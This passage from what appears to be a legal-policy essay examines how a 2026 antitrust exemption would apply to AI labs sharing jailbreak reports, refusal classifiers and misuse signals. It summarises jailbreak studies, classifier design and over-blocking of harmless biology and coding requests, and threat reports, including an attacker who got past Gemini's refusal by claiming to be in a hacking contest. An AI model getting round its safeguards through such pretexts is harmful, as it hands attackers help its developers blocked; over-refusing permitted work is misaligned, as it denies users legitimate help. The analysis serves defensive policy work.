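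Elsewhere, a report may get no real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected lab at once. A researcher who doesn't compete with any lab runs little antitrust risk in reporting a flaw. But if a nondisclosure agreement stops the researcher from telling anyone else, only the first lab can warn the others, and that warning is an exchange between competitors.

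### How far one jailbreak reaches

Microsoft's Skeleton Key tests are still among the clearest public evidence that one jailbreak can enable both the risks the bill covers and ordinary harms. In spring 2024, Microsoft tried the method on seven models from six companies, with requests about explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. It reported that the affected models complied fully on all eight subjects, although GPT-4 resisted in ordinary use. Only bioweapons is plainly a covered risk. Microsoft gave no success rates, and those models are now very old.

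Jailbreaks have always transferred unevenly between companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and tested them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded on more than 80 percent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 66 percent to Google's PaLM 2, but on only about 2 percent to Claude 2. Jailbreaks still transfer from open models to commercial ones. In a September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest described jailbreaks that carried over directly from small open models to leading commercial systems.

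FAR.AI, the AI safety nonprofit that Gleave runs, published the best recent comparison between companies, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four companies' models under identical conditions. They found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and jailbreaking each model cost under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

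The stronger pair isn't immune to jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so FAR.AI's result partly reflects its use of simple public techniques. The result still suggests that a warning is most useful to the lab with the weakest safeguards, which may not be the lab that finds the flaw.

"Universal" has a narrower meaning in FAR.AI's work than in the Skeleton Key tests. FAR.AI measured help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, all of which can be covered risks. An attack that succeeded on all three would count as very broad, but the test would not show whether it also produced fake invoices. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the testing company Gray Swan has a similar limit. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and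 6.2 percent for biological ones. The two rates are close, but the same attacks may not have succeeded in both subjects.

There seems to be no good public estimate of how often a jailbreak that works for fraud on a current model also works for weapons. A jailbreak that works for weapons may often work for fraud too, while many fraud jailbreaks may fail on questions about pathogens, because labs such as Anthropic put extra classifiers in front of their most dangerous subjects. If so, a lab that has seen a jailbreak used only for fraud has some reason to suspect that it also works for weapons, but cannot assume so.

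### Whether a jailbreak is "unauthorized access"

A jailbreak that unlocks substantial help with a bioweapon clearly falls under the bill's weapons item. The item on unauthorized access matters for reports with less direct evidence, because it requires only that the flaw "creates a substantial risk" of another listed consequence, even if no one has yet used the flaw to ask about weapons.

The U.S. Senate text counts unauthorized use as unauthorized access. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, but its examples support including them. One example is distillation, which a customer can do through an ordinary paid account. If a paying customer's queries can be unauthorized because of what the customer is doing, the same reasoning should apply to a customer who tricks the model into breaking its developer's rules.

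A plaintiff would reply that all the examples involve copying a model or tampering with it, and that extracting a forbidden answer is neither. The plaintiff could also cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license plate database for a bribe had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime statute, because he was entitled to use the database. But the wording at issue in that case concerned access, and the 2026 bill adds the word "use". The better reading is that jailbreaking a model against its developer's terms is unauthorized use, though this isn't certain because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The argument is weaker for an open model whose license authorizes any use.

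The "substantial risk" requirement will exclude more reports. For weapons, the listed consequence is that AI will "substantially facilitate" a weapon's development or deployment, so the flaw has to create a substantial risk of substantial help. Whether it does depends on what information the model can provide. A universal jailbreak may create that risk in a frontier model, but the same jailbreak does not create it in a small model that can only repeat a school chemistry book.

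It also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, at least if courts follow the reasoning behind Anthropic's scale. The scale's appendix gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in 2021. The jailbreak would score high if no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

Informed people can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. The government thought the Fable 5 jailbreak was serious enough for export controls. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A lab sued over a similar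 warning would have to persuade a court while similarly qualified experts testified against one another. A severity rating written before the lawsuit would help the lab, but a rating of zero would be hard to explain.

### Three reports under the bill

Suppose Lab A finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with nerve agents but leaves its other refusals intact. If a chemist judges the help substantial, the flaw is a covered risk under the weapons item, and a report on it clearly relates to that risk. Lab A has no other apparent reason for sending the report. If Lab B uses it to block nerve agent answers and keeps it away from unrelated teams, both companies should be exempt.

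Now suppose the jailbreak produces only fake invoices or sexual images of real people, and Lab A has checked that the model still refuses weapons requests. The attacker's use is unauthorized, but it doesn't create a substantial risk of any listed consequence, so the exemption doesn't apply, however many victims there are. The companies would have to defend the exchange under the rule of reason.

This report could still qualify if a covered nation were behind the abuse. The covered-nation clause of the unauthorized access item has no threshold of harm. North Korea, one of those nations, runs online fraud to raise money. If its operators used the jailbreak to write fake invoices, the flaw would apparently be a covered risk, though it would not be if a gang in Ohio used it the same way. The clause could also have mattered in the Fable 5 affair. Fortune relayed a Semafor report that the government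 suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak Amazon found. If the suspicion was correct, the flaw might have qualified even if it was as minor as Anthropic said.

The third report, the one in the example exchange, describes a universal jailbreak and includes examples of both fraud and weapons requests. The flaw is a covered risk under the weapons item and probably under the unauthorized access item too, and the report relates to both. The remaining question is Lab A's purpose. The head of safety's reason for approving the report is strong evidence in Lab A's favor. A plaintiff would point out that the fraud team found the flaw, that some of the examples concern fraud, and that the covering message promised help with scams. Lab A should probably win, but only after a dispute over facts.

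A shared jailbreak report would be less likely to qualify for the exemption if a court judged its purpose by counting examples. Seven-eighths of Microsoft's Skeleton Key tests concerned subjects other than bioweapons, although they all exposed a single flaw that affected bioweapons as much as anything else. The lab sharing a report could protect itself by deleting the fraud examples, but the lab receiving it would then know less about how far the flaw reaches. The second lab might add a filter for weapons questions and consider the problem solved.

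### Sharing before anyone knows the reach

In the example, Lab A learned about the weapons answers only because a tester was curious. If the tester had stopped at fake invoices, Lab A would have had a fraud jailbreak without knowing what else it could unlock. Lab A could and should try weapons questions on its own model. It could also try them on Lab B's public chatbot, although, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. It could not test Lab B's unreleased models, or versions that Lab B offers only to selected customers. Lab B could test those, but only after receiving the jailbreak. Lab A would therefore have to share it before anyone knows whether there is a covered risk.

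The bill's wording supports protecting a good-faith request to find out whether a fraud jailbreak also unlocks weapons help, and a court should do so even if the answer is no. The protected purposes include identifying, evaluating, testing and investigating a covered risk, as well as preventing one, and the bill defines a covered risk as a "potential" for AI to do certain things. A company that is still identifying a risk doesn't yet know everything about it. If protection required the risk to turn out to be real, the word "identifying" would have very little effect, and Lab A would learn whether its message had been exempt only after Lab B replied.

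A plaintiff could still argue that the information must relate to "a covered artificial intelligence security risk", and that information about a flaw which never threatened anyone with a weapon does not relate to one. More importantly, Lab A has to prove its purpose. Almost any jailbreak might also work on weapons questions, so a company that cited that possibility in every scam report would soon lose credibility. Lab A would have a much stronger case if it had first asked its own model some weapons questions, recorded a few worrying answers, and then asked Lab B a specific question. That might take only hours if the right specialists are free, but a small company may have nobody who can judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous.

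A negative result creates a different problem for the recipient. Suppose Lab B runs the tests and finds that the jailbreak gets no weapons help from any of its models. Lab A should keep its exemption, because its request was still an investigation. But Lab B now knows how to make its own chatbot write fake invoices, and it will almost certainly fix the flaw. Although fixing its own product is lawful in itself, Lab B would be using the report to prevent fraud, and it could lose the exemption that covered receiving the report.

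## Shared refusal classifiers

The refusal classifier in the example exchange gives every request 12 scores, two for covered risks and ten for ordinary harms. Lab A can separate those scores far more easily than it can divide a jailbreak report, so the classifier should fit the exemption better. But this depends on how a court measures an "insubstantial part" and on whether Lab B only receives the classifier or also promises to use it.

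### How companies build a classifier

A classifier starts with a written policy. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, written in ordinary sentences about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives a chemistry example that allows explanations of household chemicals but not of how to purify restricted ones. Without a list of permitted subjects, a classifier tends to block harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

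The developer then needs examples of permitted and prohibited text. People can label real conversations, or a language model can write synthetic ones. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write both kinds of requests and answers. Its researchers multiply these by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and add harmless conversations from contractors. They then train a smaller language model to predict whether a text is permitted or prohibited.

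The classifier outputs a score, roughly the probability that the text is harmful. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Anthropic's 2025 system scored an answer after every token, predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the answer partway through.

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold avoids both errors. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. After Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also interrupted more routine coding and debugging.

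The margin was widest in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes refusals of basic anatomy and physiology questions from medical exams, although the researchers couldn't tell from outside whether the classifier caused them. In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85 percent. Changing a few paragraphs of policy can therefore alter what customers get from the product, which matters when competitors start discussing those paragraphs.

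### Narrow classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained a better-balanced version to block chemical weapons information. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of live traffic and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty did produce one universal jailbreak.

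The successor works in two stages, as described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, checks every exchange at almost no cost. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which considers the question and answer together. The system combines the two scores, each a logit (a rescaled probability):

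z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the earlier rate. The system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break it, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

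The new design explains less of the drop in refusals than it appears to, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic. The computing savings are more impressive, since the new system's overhead is 3.5 percent of the older one's.

Refusals can also rise again as models become more capable. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Its cyber safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

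A narrow classifier can still guard against both catastrophic and ordinary harm. Fable 5's cyber classifier covers sabotage of power and water systems, but Anthropic also designed it to block stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone's device. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for requests to make or acquire controlled drugs and toxic chemicals. In one test, the filter stopped 93.9 percent of such requests about risky compounds and held the rest for human review. Medicines and new recreational drugs make up 88.5 percent of the compounds in its reference collection. A lab that shared a similar filter to guard against nerve agents would therefore also share a great deal of information about drugs.

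### General classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard is a free classifier for many kinds of harm. Version 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories violated, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation. Meta took the categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and wrote in its *Llama Guard 3 8B* documentation that it hoped to encourage adoption of industry standards.

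*AILuminate* (2025) defines the 12 categories on the consortium's current list. Only one, indiscriminate weapons, plainly matches a covered risk, but it also includes cluster munitions. Hacking is in "nonviolent crimes", along with fraud, arson, drug offenses and illegal gunmaking. A company whose data used these labels would have to relabel that whole category to separate out the cyberattack examples.

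OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons about whether a text violates a written policy that the operator supplies with it, instead of using fixed categories. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that required correct labels under several policies at once, with no partial credit. The larger version got 46.3 percent right, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2 percent for OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that running gpt-oss-safeguard on everything a platform carries would be slow and expensive. OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its computing power for safety reasoning in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules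 on the Fly*.

General classifiers still miss a lot. In the tests in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 64 percent of harmful requests and 53 percent of harmful answers. Newer classifiers do better, and they can be small. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one with about 0.3 billion parameters that had an F1 score of 82.7 on harmful answers. The best model in the comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were right. False alarms remain common. In one test in *Exstill* (2026), false-alarm rates ranged from 17.8 to 29.2 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. The mix of requests in benchmarks differs from that in live traffic, so these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 percent.

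### Which parts a company can share

The policy text is the easiest part to share because it doesn't depend on any particular model and a lawyer can delete the paragraphs on fraud. Lab B could immediately give the text to gpt-oss-safeguard or use it to generate its own training data.

Training examples are nearly as portable. Sharma and colleagues point out that the same labeled data can train different kinds of safeguard, so Lab B could use Lab A's examples to build a probe for its own model. Good data is also scarce. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of many downloadable classifiers, and much of it is in-house, including the 1.19 million examples behind Qwen3Guard. But examples that give detailed help with weapons are dangerous in themselves, and licenses can restrict how data is used. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026),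 which builds a small classifier on the MLCommons categories, had to track datasets such as BeaverTails, whose license forbids commercial use.

Weights are harder to share, at least for the best narrow systems. Anthropic's probe works on the activations of one Claude model, and its output would be meaningless on a rival's model. The second stage is a modified Claude Haiku 4.5, so sharing its weights would give a competitor a version of a product that Anthropic sells. Stand-alone classifiers such as Llama Guard avoid both problems, but they use the same weights for all categories. A sender can therefore switch off the fraud score but can't easily remove what the model has learned about fraud.

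The threshold is of little use to Lab B, because a score of 0.7 may mean different things from different classifiers, and the two labs have different customers. Lab B can set its own threshold without help, as Cunningham and colleagues set some of theirs, by choosing a tolerable refusal rate (they used 0.1 percent on a public collection of chatbot conversations) and adjusting the threshold until the classifier reaches it. But an exchange of thresholds could help a plaintiff show that two competitors compared how strict their products are.

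The exemption imposes the same conditions on information, such as a policy or threshold, as on assistance, such as data or weights. The form in which Lab A shares its classifier therefore matters less than its purpose.

### Three ways to measure an "insubstantial part"

The bill's phrase "insubstantial part" describes a fraction but doesn't give its denominator. Suppose that Lab A's classifier flagged 10,000 requests last month, 60 of them under the two weapons categories and 9,940 under the other ten. A court could measure the part outside the bill in at least three ways:

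| What the court measures | Part for other purposes | Result for Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Categories in the classifier | 10 of 12, or 83 percent | Not exempt |
| Requests the classifier flagged | 9,940 of 10,000, or 99.4 percent | Not exempt |
| Lab A's reason for sending it | Little or none, if the court believes the head of safety | Probably exempt |

The file, the sender and the recipient are the same in every row. In the first two rows, no plausible meaning of "insubstantial" would bring Lab A within the exemption. In the third, Lab A would not need to rely on that word if weapons were its only reason for sharing the file.

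The category count has some support in the text, which refers to a "part" of an action. A plaintiff could argue that sending 12 scores is an action with 12 parts, ten of which serve other purposes. But the number of categories depends on who draws them up. If Lab A merged its ten ordinary categories into one called "other abuse", the uncovered part would fall from 83 percent to 33 percent without any change in what the classifier blocks. Dividing the weapons categories more finely would lower it further.

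Counting flagged requests is probably worse, although it looks more objective. Scammers greatly outnumber people trying to make pathogens, so nearly any general classifier would fail, however useful it was against weapons. The count also rewards bad calibration. If Lab A lowered the threshold for weapons until the classifier flagged another 5,000 harmless biology questions, the uncovered part would drop to 9,940 of 15,000, or 66 percent, even though the classifier would be worse. All flags also count equally, although one of the 60 weapons requests could matter more than the 9,940 others combined.

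The denominator is better read as Lab A's reasons, because "purpose" normally refers to why someone acts, and what a tool flags later is only an effect of sending it. A court could still use the first two counts as evidence of those reasons, and the classifier would be stronger evidence against Lab A than the jailbreak report. Lab A could not have described the jailbreak without also helping Lab B to stop scams, but it could have switched off ten of the classifier's scores. Leaving them on suggests that it was not thinking only of weapons.

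Lab A could give decent reasons for sending the whole classifier. Trimming it takes time and may make the remaining scores less accurate, and engineers tend to send the file they have. A message written the day it was sent, giving these reasons, would help. But Lab A bears the burden of proof, so a cautious lawyer would probably tell it to send only the two weapons scores. Lab B would then get no help with the ten harms that produce 99.4 percent of the flags.

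### Supplying a classifier and agreeing to use it

In the example, Lab B switches on all 12 categories because they work well, and Lab A did not ask it to. If the labs had agreed to switch them all on, or to refuse any request scoring above 0.5, they would have jointly fixed a feature of two competing products.

Customers notice refusals. Shao and colleagues asked 22 models for help making, preparing or acquiring 100 compounds that official and scientific sources mark as risky. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave substantial help in 10 percent of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 34 percent and Kimi K2.6 in 96 percent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also found that refusal rates on biology tasks varied widely between companies, and concluded that there is no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. A biologist whose questions one model refuses can try another. Users had that option when Fable 5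 launched with almost all of biology blocked, which probably gave Anthropic one more reason to fix the classifier quickly. An agreement among the leading labs to keep equally wide margins would have removed that option.

American carmakers faced a similar problem in 1969, when the Justice Department sued the four main manufacturers and their trade association over an arrangement to share pollution-control technology. The government objected that the companies had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing it. They settled without a trial, so the case set no precedent on when sharing technology becomes a restraint on competition, but it shows how sharing can lead to such a restraint.

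Under the 2026 bill, supplying a classifier counts as an exchange of assistance. An agreement to refuse the same requests is closer to the provision on delays and limits, which requires advance notice. Two labs could use that provision to agree to block the same pathogen questions, but not to adopt a common rule on scams, sexual content or drug information.

Without the exemption, the antitrust risk of a shared classifier would depend heavily on what it blocks. If two chatbots both stopped writing fake invoices, few customers could complain in court, and harm to competition would be hard to prove. But many honest customers want explicit fiction, frank information about drugs, or help with penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. If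 it decides that alone, a rival can win those customers by being more permissive. If its rivals have all agreed to block it too, those customers can't get the help elsewhere, and a court might see the agreement as a restriction of output.

Two labs that run the same classifier at its default settings will refuse many of the same requests, and a plaintiff could cite their messages to each other as evidence of an unwritten agreement. If Lab A is sharing its classifier with Lab B, it can reduce that risk by leaving out its thresholds and telling Lab B to decide for itself what to block. Lab A should also avoid asking afterwards which categories Lab B switched on.

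Shared definitions carry less antitrust risk if everyone remains free to depart from them. MLCommons developed its hazard categories in a working group open to all, describes most of them as a minimum that some companies will exceed, and lets users drop the categories for sexual content and specialized advice where they don't apply. Two labs can use its definition of fraud and still compete over how much fraud to block.

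### Publishing the classifier

Lab A could also publish its classifier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only joint conduct, so if Lab A decides alone to publish, it probably needs no exemption, whichever harms the classifier blocks. Meta and OpenAI have both published classifiers, which smaller companies that no lab would think of contacting can use. Maginative reported that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox jointly set up a nonprofit called ROOST in 2025 to build open safety tools for smaller platforms. Members of a joint project like that can't argue that they acted alone, but they are harder to accuse of keeping something from competitors because the project's output is public.

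Publishing the settings doesn't protect a side agreement. If Lab A and Lab B had agreed beforehand that both would adopt the published settings, a court would judge that agreement separately from the publication.

The bigger limit is that attackers can download the classifier too. They can test thousands of disguised requests on their own computers, where no company can see them or close their accounts, and use only those that pass. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for security reasons. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without any additional biological or cybersecurity data, which let the company rely on its earlier assessment of the risks of releasing the underlying models. That was prudent, but those are two of the subjects where a better classifier would matter most.

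Publication therefore works best for ordinary harms, which the 2026 bill leaves out. A scammer who gets past a public fraud filter does limited damage each time, and the filter will still stop many others. Because a single person who gets past a weapons filter could do enormous damage, labs have good reason to share those filters privately, which is the kind of sharing the bill protects. Lab A could publish its ten ordinary scores and send the two weapons scores only to Lab B, if it is willing to maintain two classifiers instead of one.

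## Shared misuse detection methods and signals

A refusal classifier evaluates one exchange at a time, so it can miss abuse that is visible only across many accounts. Misuse detection looks for these wider patterns. Its methods include grouping similar conversations, linking accounts that one person controls, and scoring how worrying an account's behavior is. The methods themselves don't identify anyone and can stay useful for years. Signals, such as an email address or a payment card, can identify a company's customer and may become outdated within days.

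Labs need one another's signals because offenders move between companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and the same people may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

### How Clio finds abuse

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one method. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that turns a mass of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

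1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio also counts simple things, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings by k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that looks for k central points μ that make the total squared distance from each embedding x to its nearest central point, Σ‖x − μ‖², as small as possible.
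3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio sorts thousands of clusters into a hierarchy with a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the result on a map, which they can color by growth rate or by the scores of safety classifiers.

On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which even a small lab could afford.

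For general research, Clio leaves out private details, discards clusters from too few accounts, and has a model remove any summary that still reveals private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could still be extracted. For safety work, Anthropic skips the last two steps and lets a few authorized staff trace clusters back to accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be a coordinated spam operation. Clio also exposed a network that used one complex prompt template to produce sexual role-play, and people reselling access to Claude.

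Tamkin and colleagues also had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Across clusters, the scores broadly agreed with Anthropic's safety classifiers (a correlation of 0.71). The disagreements revealed that the classifiers had been wrongly flagging résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

None of these examples involves a covered risk, partly because Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, so it is better at catching spammers than at catching a lone person trying to make a pathogen. If Lab A sent Lab B a similar method and gave weapons as its only reason, a plaintiff would ask what the method had caught so far. Lab A would have a better answer if the method linked accounts behind a relay, a service that passes many people's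 requests through shared accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties, and hid their locations.

The antitrust risk of sharing a method is low if Lab A sends only the code and prompts. Sharing the clusters from its own usage data would show a competitor what Lab A's customers do, which Tamkin and colleagues give as one reason companies keep usage data private. Lab A could also publish the method, as Anthropic did, and would then probably need no exemption.

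### What a signal can get wrong

According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and hashed prompts as useful signals for detecting the copying of models through mass querying. The same signals work against scammers. Payment patterns are also useful.

| Signal | What the recipient can do | How it can mislead |
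|---|---|---|
| Account name or email address | Search its own registrations | Offenders can open new accounts under other names |
| Network address | Look for traffic from the same place | Many unrelated people may share one address |
| Payment pattern | Find accounts that use the same card or batch of cards | The card may belong to a theft victim |
| Behavioral pattern | Find accounts that use the same prompt template or timetable | Honest businesses automate their work too |
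| Hashed prompt | Check whether it has received the same prompt | Changing one character breaks the match |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Lab A can send Lab B the hash of a dangerous prompt without sending the prompt itself, and Lab B can compare it with hashes of the prompts it has received.

A simple signal can connect two investigations. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But criminals increasingly hide behind other people's accounts. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use a model) and blended the traffic with the key owners' own. Another account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to write a grant application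 for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A rival company that received only the account name could easily blame the wrong person.

Privacy law applies separately to any signal that identifies a person, whether or not the antitrust exemption covers it.

### Groups that cross the bill's line

Recent threat reports describe several groups that commit ordinary crimes and also do work that might create a covered risk. Anthropic suspects that a group it calls GTG-50014 is made up of affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. One member searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, and ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Members also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and demanded a ransom for it. They claimed they could remotely control the charging current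 of electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Card fraud and extortion are ordinary harms, but control over enough chargers might threaten a power grid, which could be a covered risk.

Lab A couldn't separate the signals of catastrophic harm from those of ordinary harm, because a network address that leads Lab B to the group also leads it to the card shop, the extortion and the chargers.

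A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 first targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies. It stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It also opened accounts in bulk by defeating identity checks. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying and failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. If that model could have given substantial help with cyber weapons, a weakness that let the group reach it would probably have been a covered risk, even though the group's motive was financial.

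Some criminal groups divide the work of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that criminals known as TeamPCP hid a password-stealing program in popular software, including a tool that connects applications to AI models. They then made money from the stolen passwords by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. A signal about TeamPCP might therefore concern only theft when Lab A sends it, but also concern ransomware a week later.

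Whether the exemption covers a signal can depend as much on who is behind an account as on what the account does. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes North Korean operators who used Gemini to research cryptocurrency and write lures, as part of a wider effort to raise money for the regime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers North Koreans who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud. Signals about both schemes might qualify because a covered nation benefits, but a lab often learns who is behind an account last, if at all.

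Other serious cases fall outside the bill. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps told users that everyone was human. Other companies' models edited the photographs and suggested replies for the real people mixed in with the personas, so Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. The studio's location in China does not by itself mean that the Chinese state controls it, and the bill would probably not have protected that sharing. Anthropic shared the findings without any exemption, presumably because it thought existing law allowed it.

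The bill also leaves out conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. The cell was also developing a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers. Unless a covered nation controls the cell, the bill would protect a warning to a rival lab about the cell's accounts no more than a warning about the dating apps.

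### Where an "offensive cyber weapon" begins

The bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon", and its scope depends heavily on what the term means. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Signals about most of those accounts could relate to a covered risk if any malware counts as a weapon, but perhaps only a handful could if the term is limited to tools fit for a military attack.

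A plaintiff would argue for the narrow reading because the phrase comes at the end of a list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and courts often interpret a word by the words around it. A program that steals browser passwords seems unlike the weapons on that list.

Lab A could reply that the separate item on critical infrastructure requires a likely significant impact, while the weapons item has no such threshold. If a cyber weapon had to be capable of disruption on that scale, listing cyber weapons would add little.

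A workable middle reading would cover code built to break into, damage or take over other people's systems. Google found criminals planning mass attacks with an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit got past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. That exploit would probably count, and so would ransomware. There would be a good case for including the remote-access trojan that Russian-speaking criminals tried to build with ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's case study *Cyber Operation* (2025), and a weaker case for including their password stealers. A card shop and a fake dating profile would not count. A phishing email that asks for a bank transfer wouldn't either, but one that delivers ransomware might, because the bill covers help with deploying a weapon as well as developing it.

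Under this reading, a teenager's crude trojan would qualify if AI had substantially helped to write it, but a gang's theft of an airline's entire passenger database would not if the gang used no weapon. Many of the break-ins in Anthropic's report began with a stolen password or key, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The infrastructure item wouldn't always cover data theft either. In 2025 an extortion campaign that used Claude Code hit at least 17 organizations, including healthcare and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Stealing a hospital's records and threatening to publish them is a serious crime, but it may not disrupt the hospital's services.

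Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a lab would be unwise to rely on the phrase to cover routine malware. It would be safer to record what the code could do, to whom, and why that went beyond theft.

### Sending a signal before the intent is clear

A lab may never find out what a user intended. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes an attacker with suspected links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but it gave useful answers after the attacker claimed to be competing in a hacking contest. Google points out that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless.

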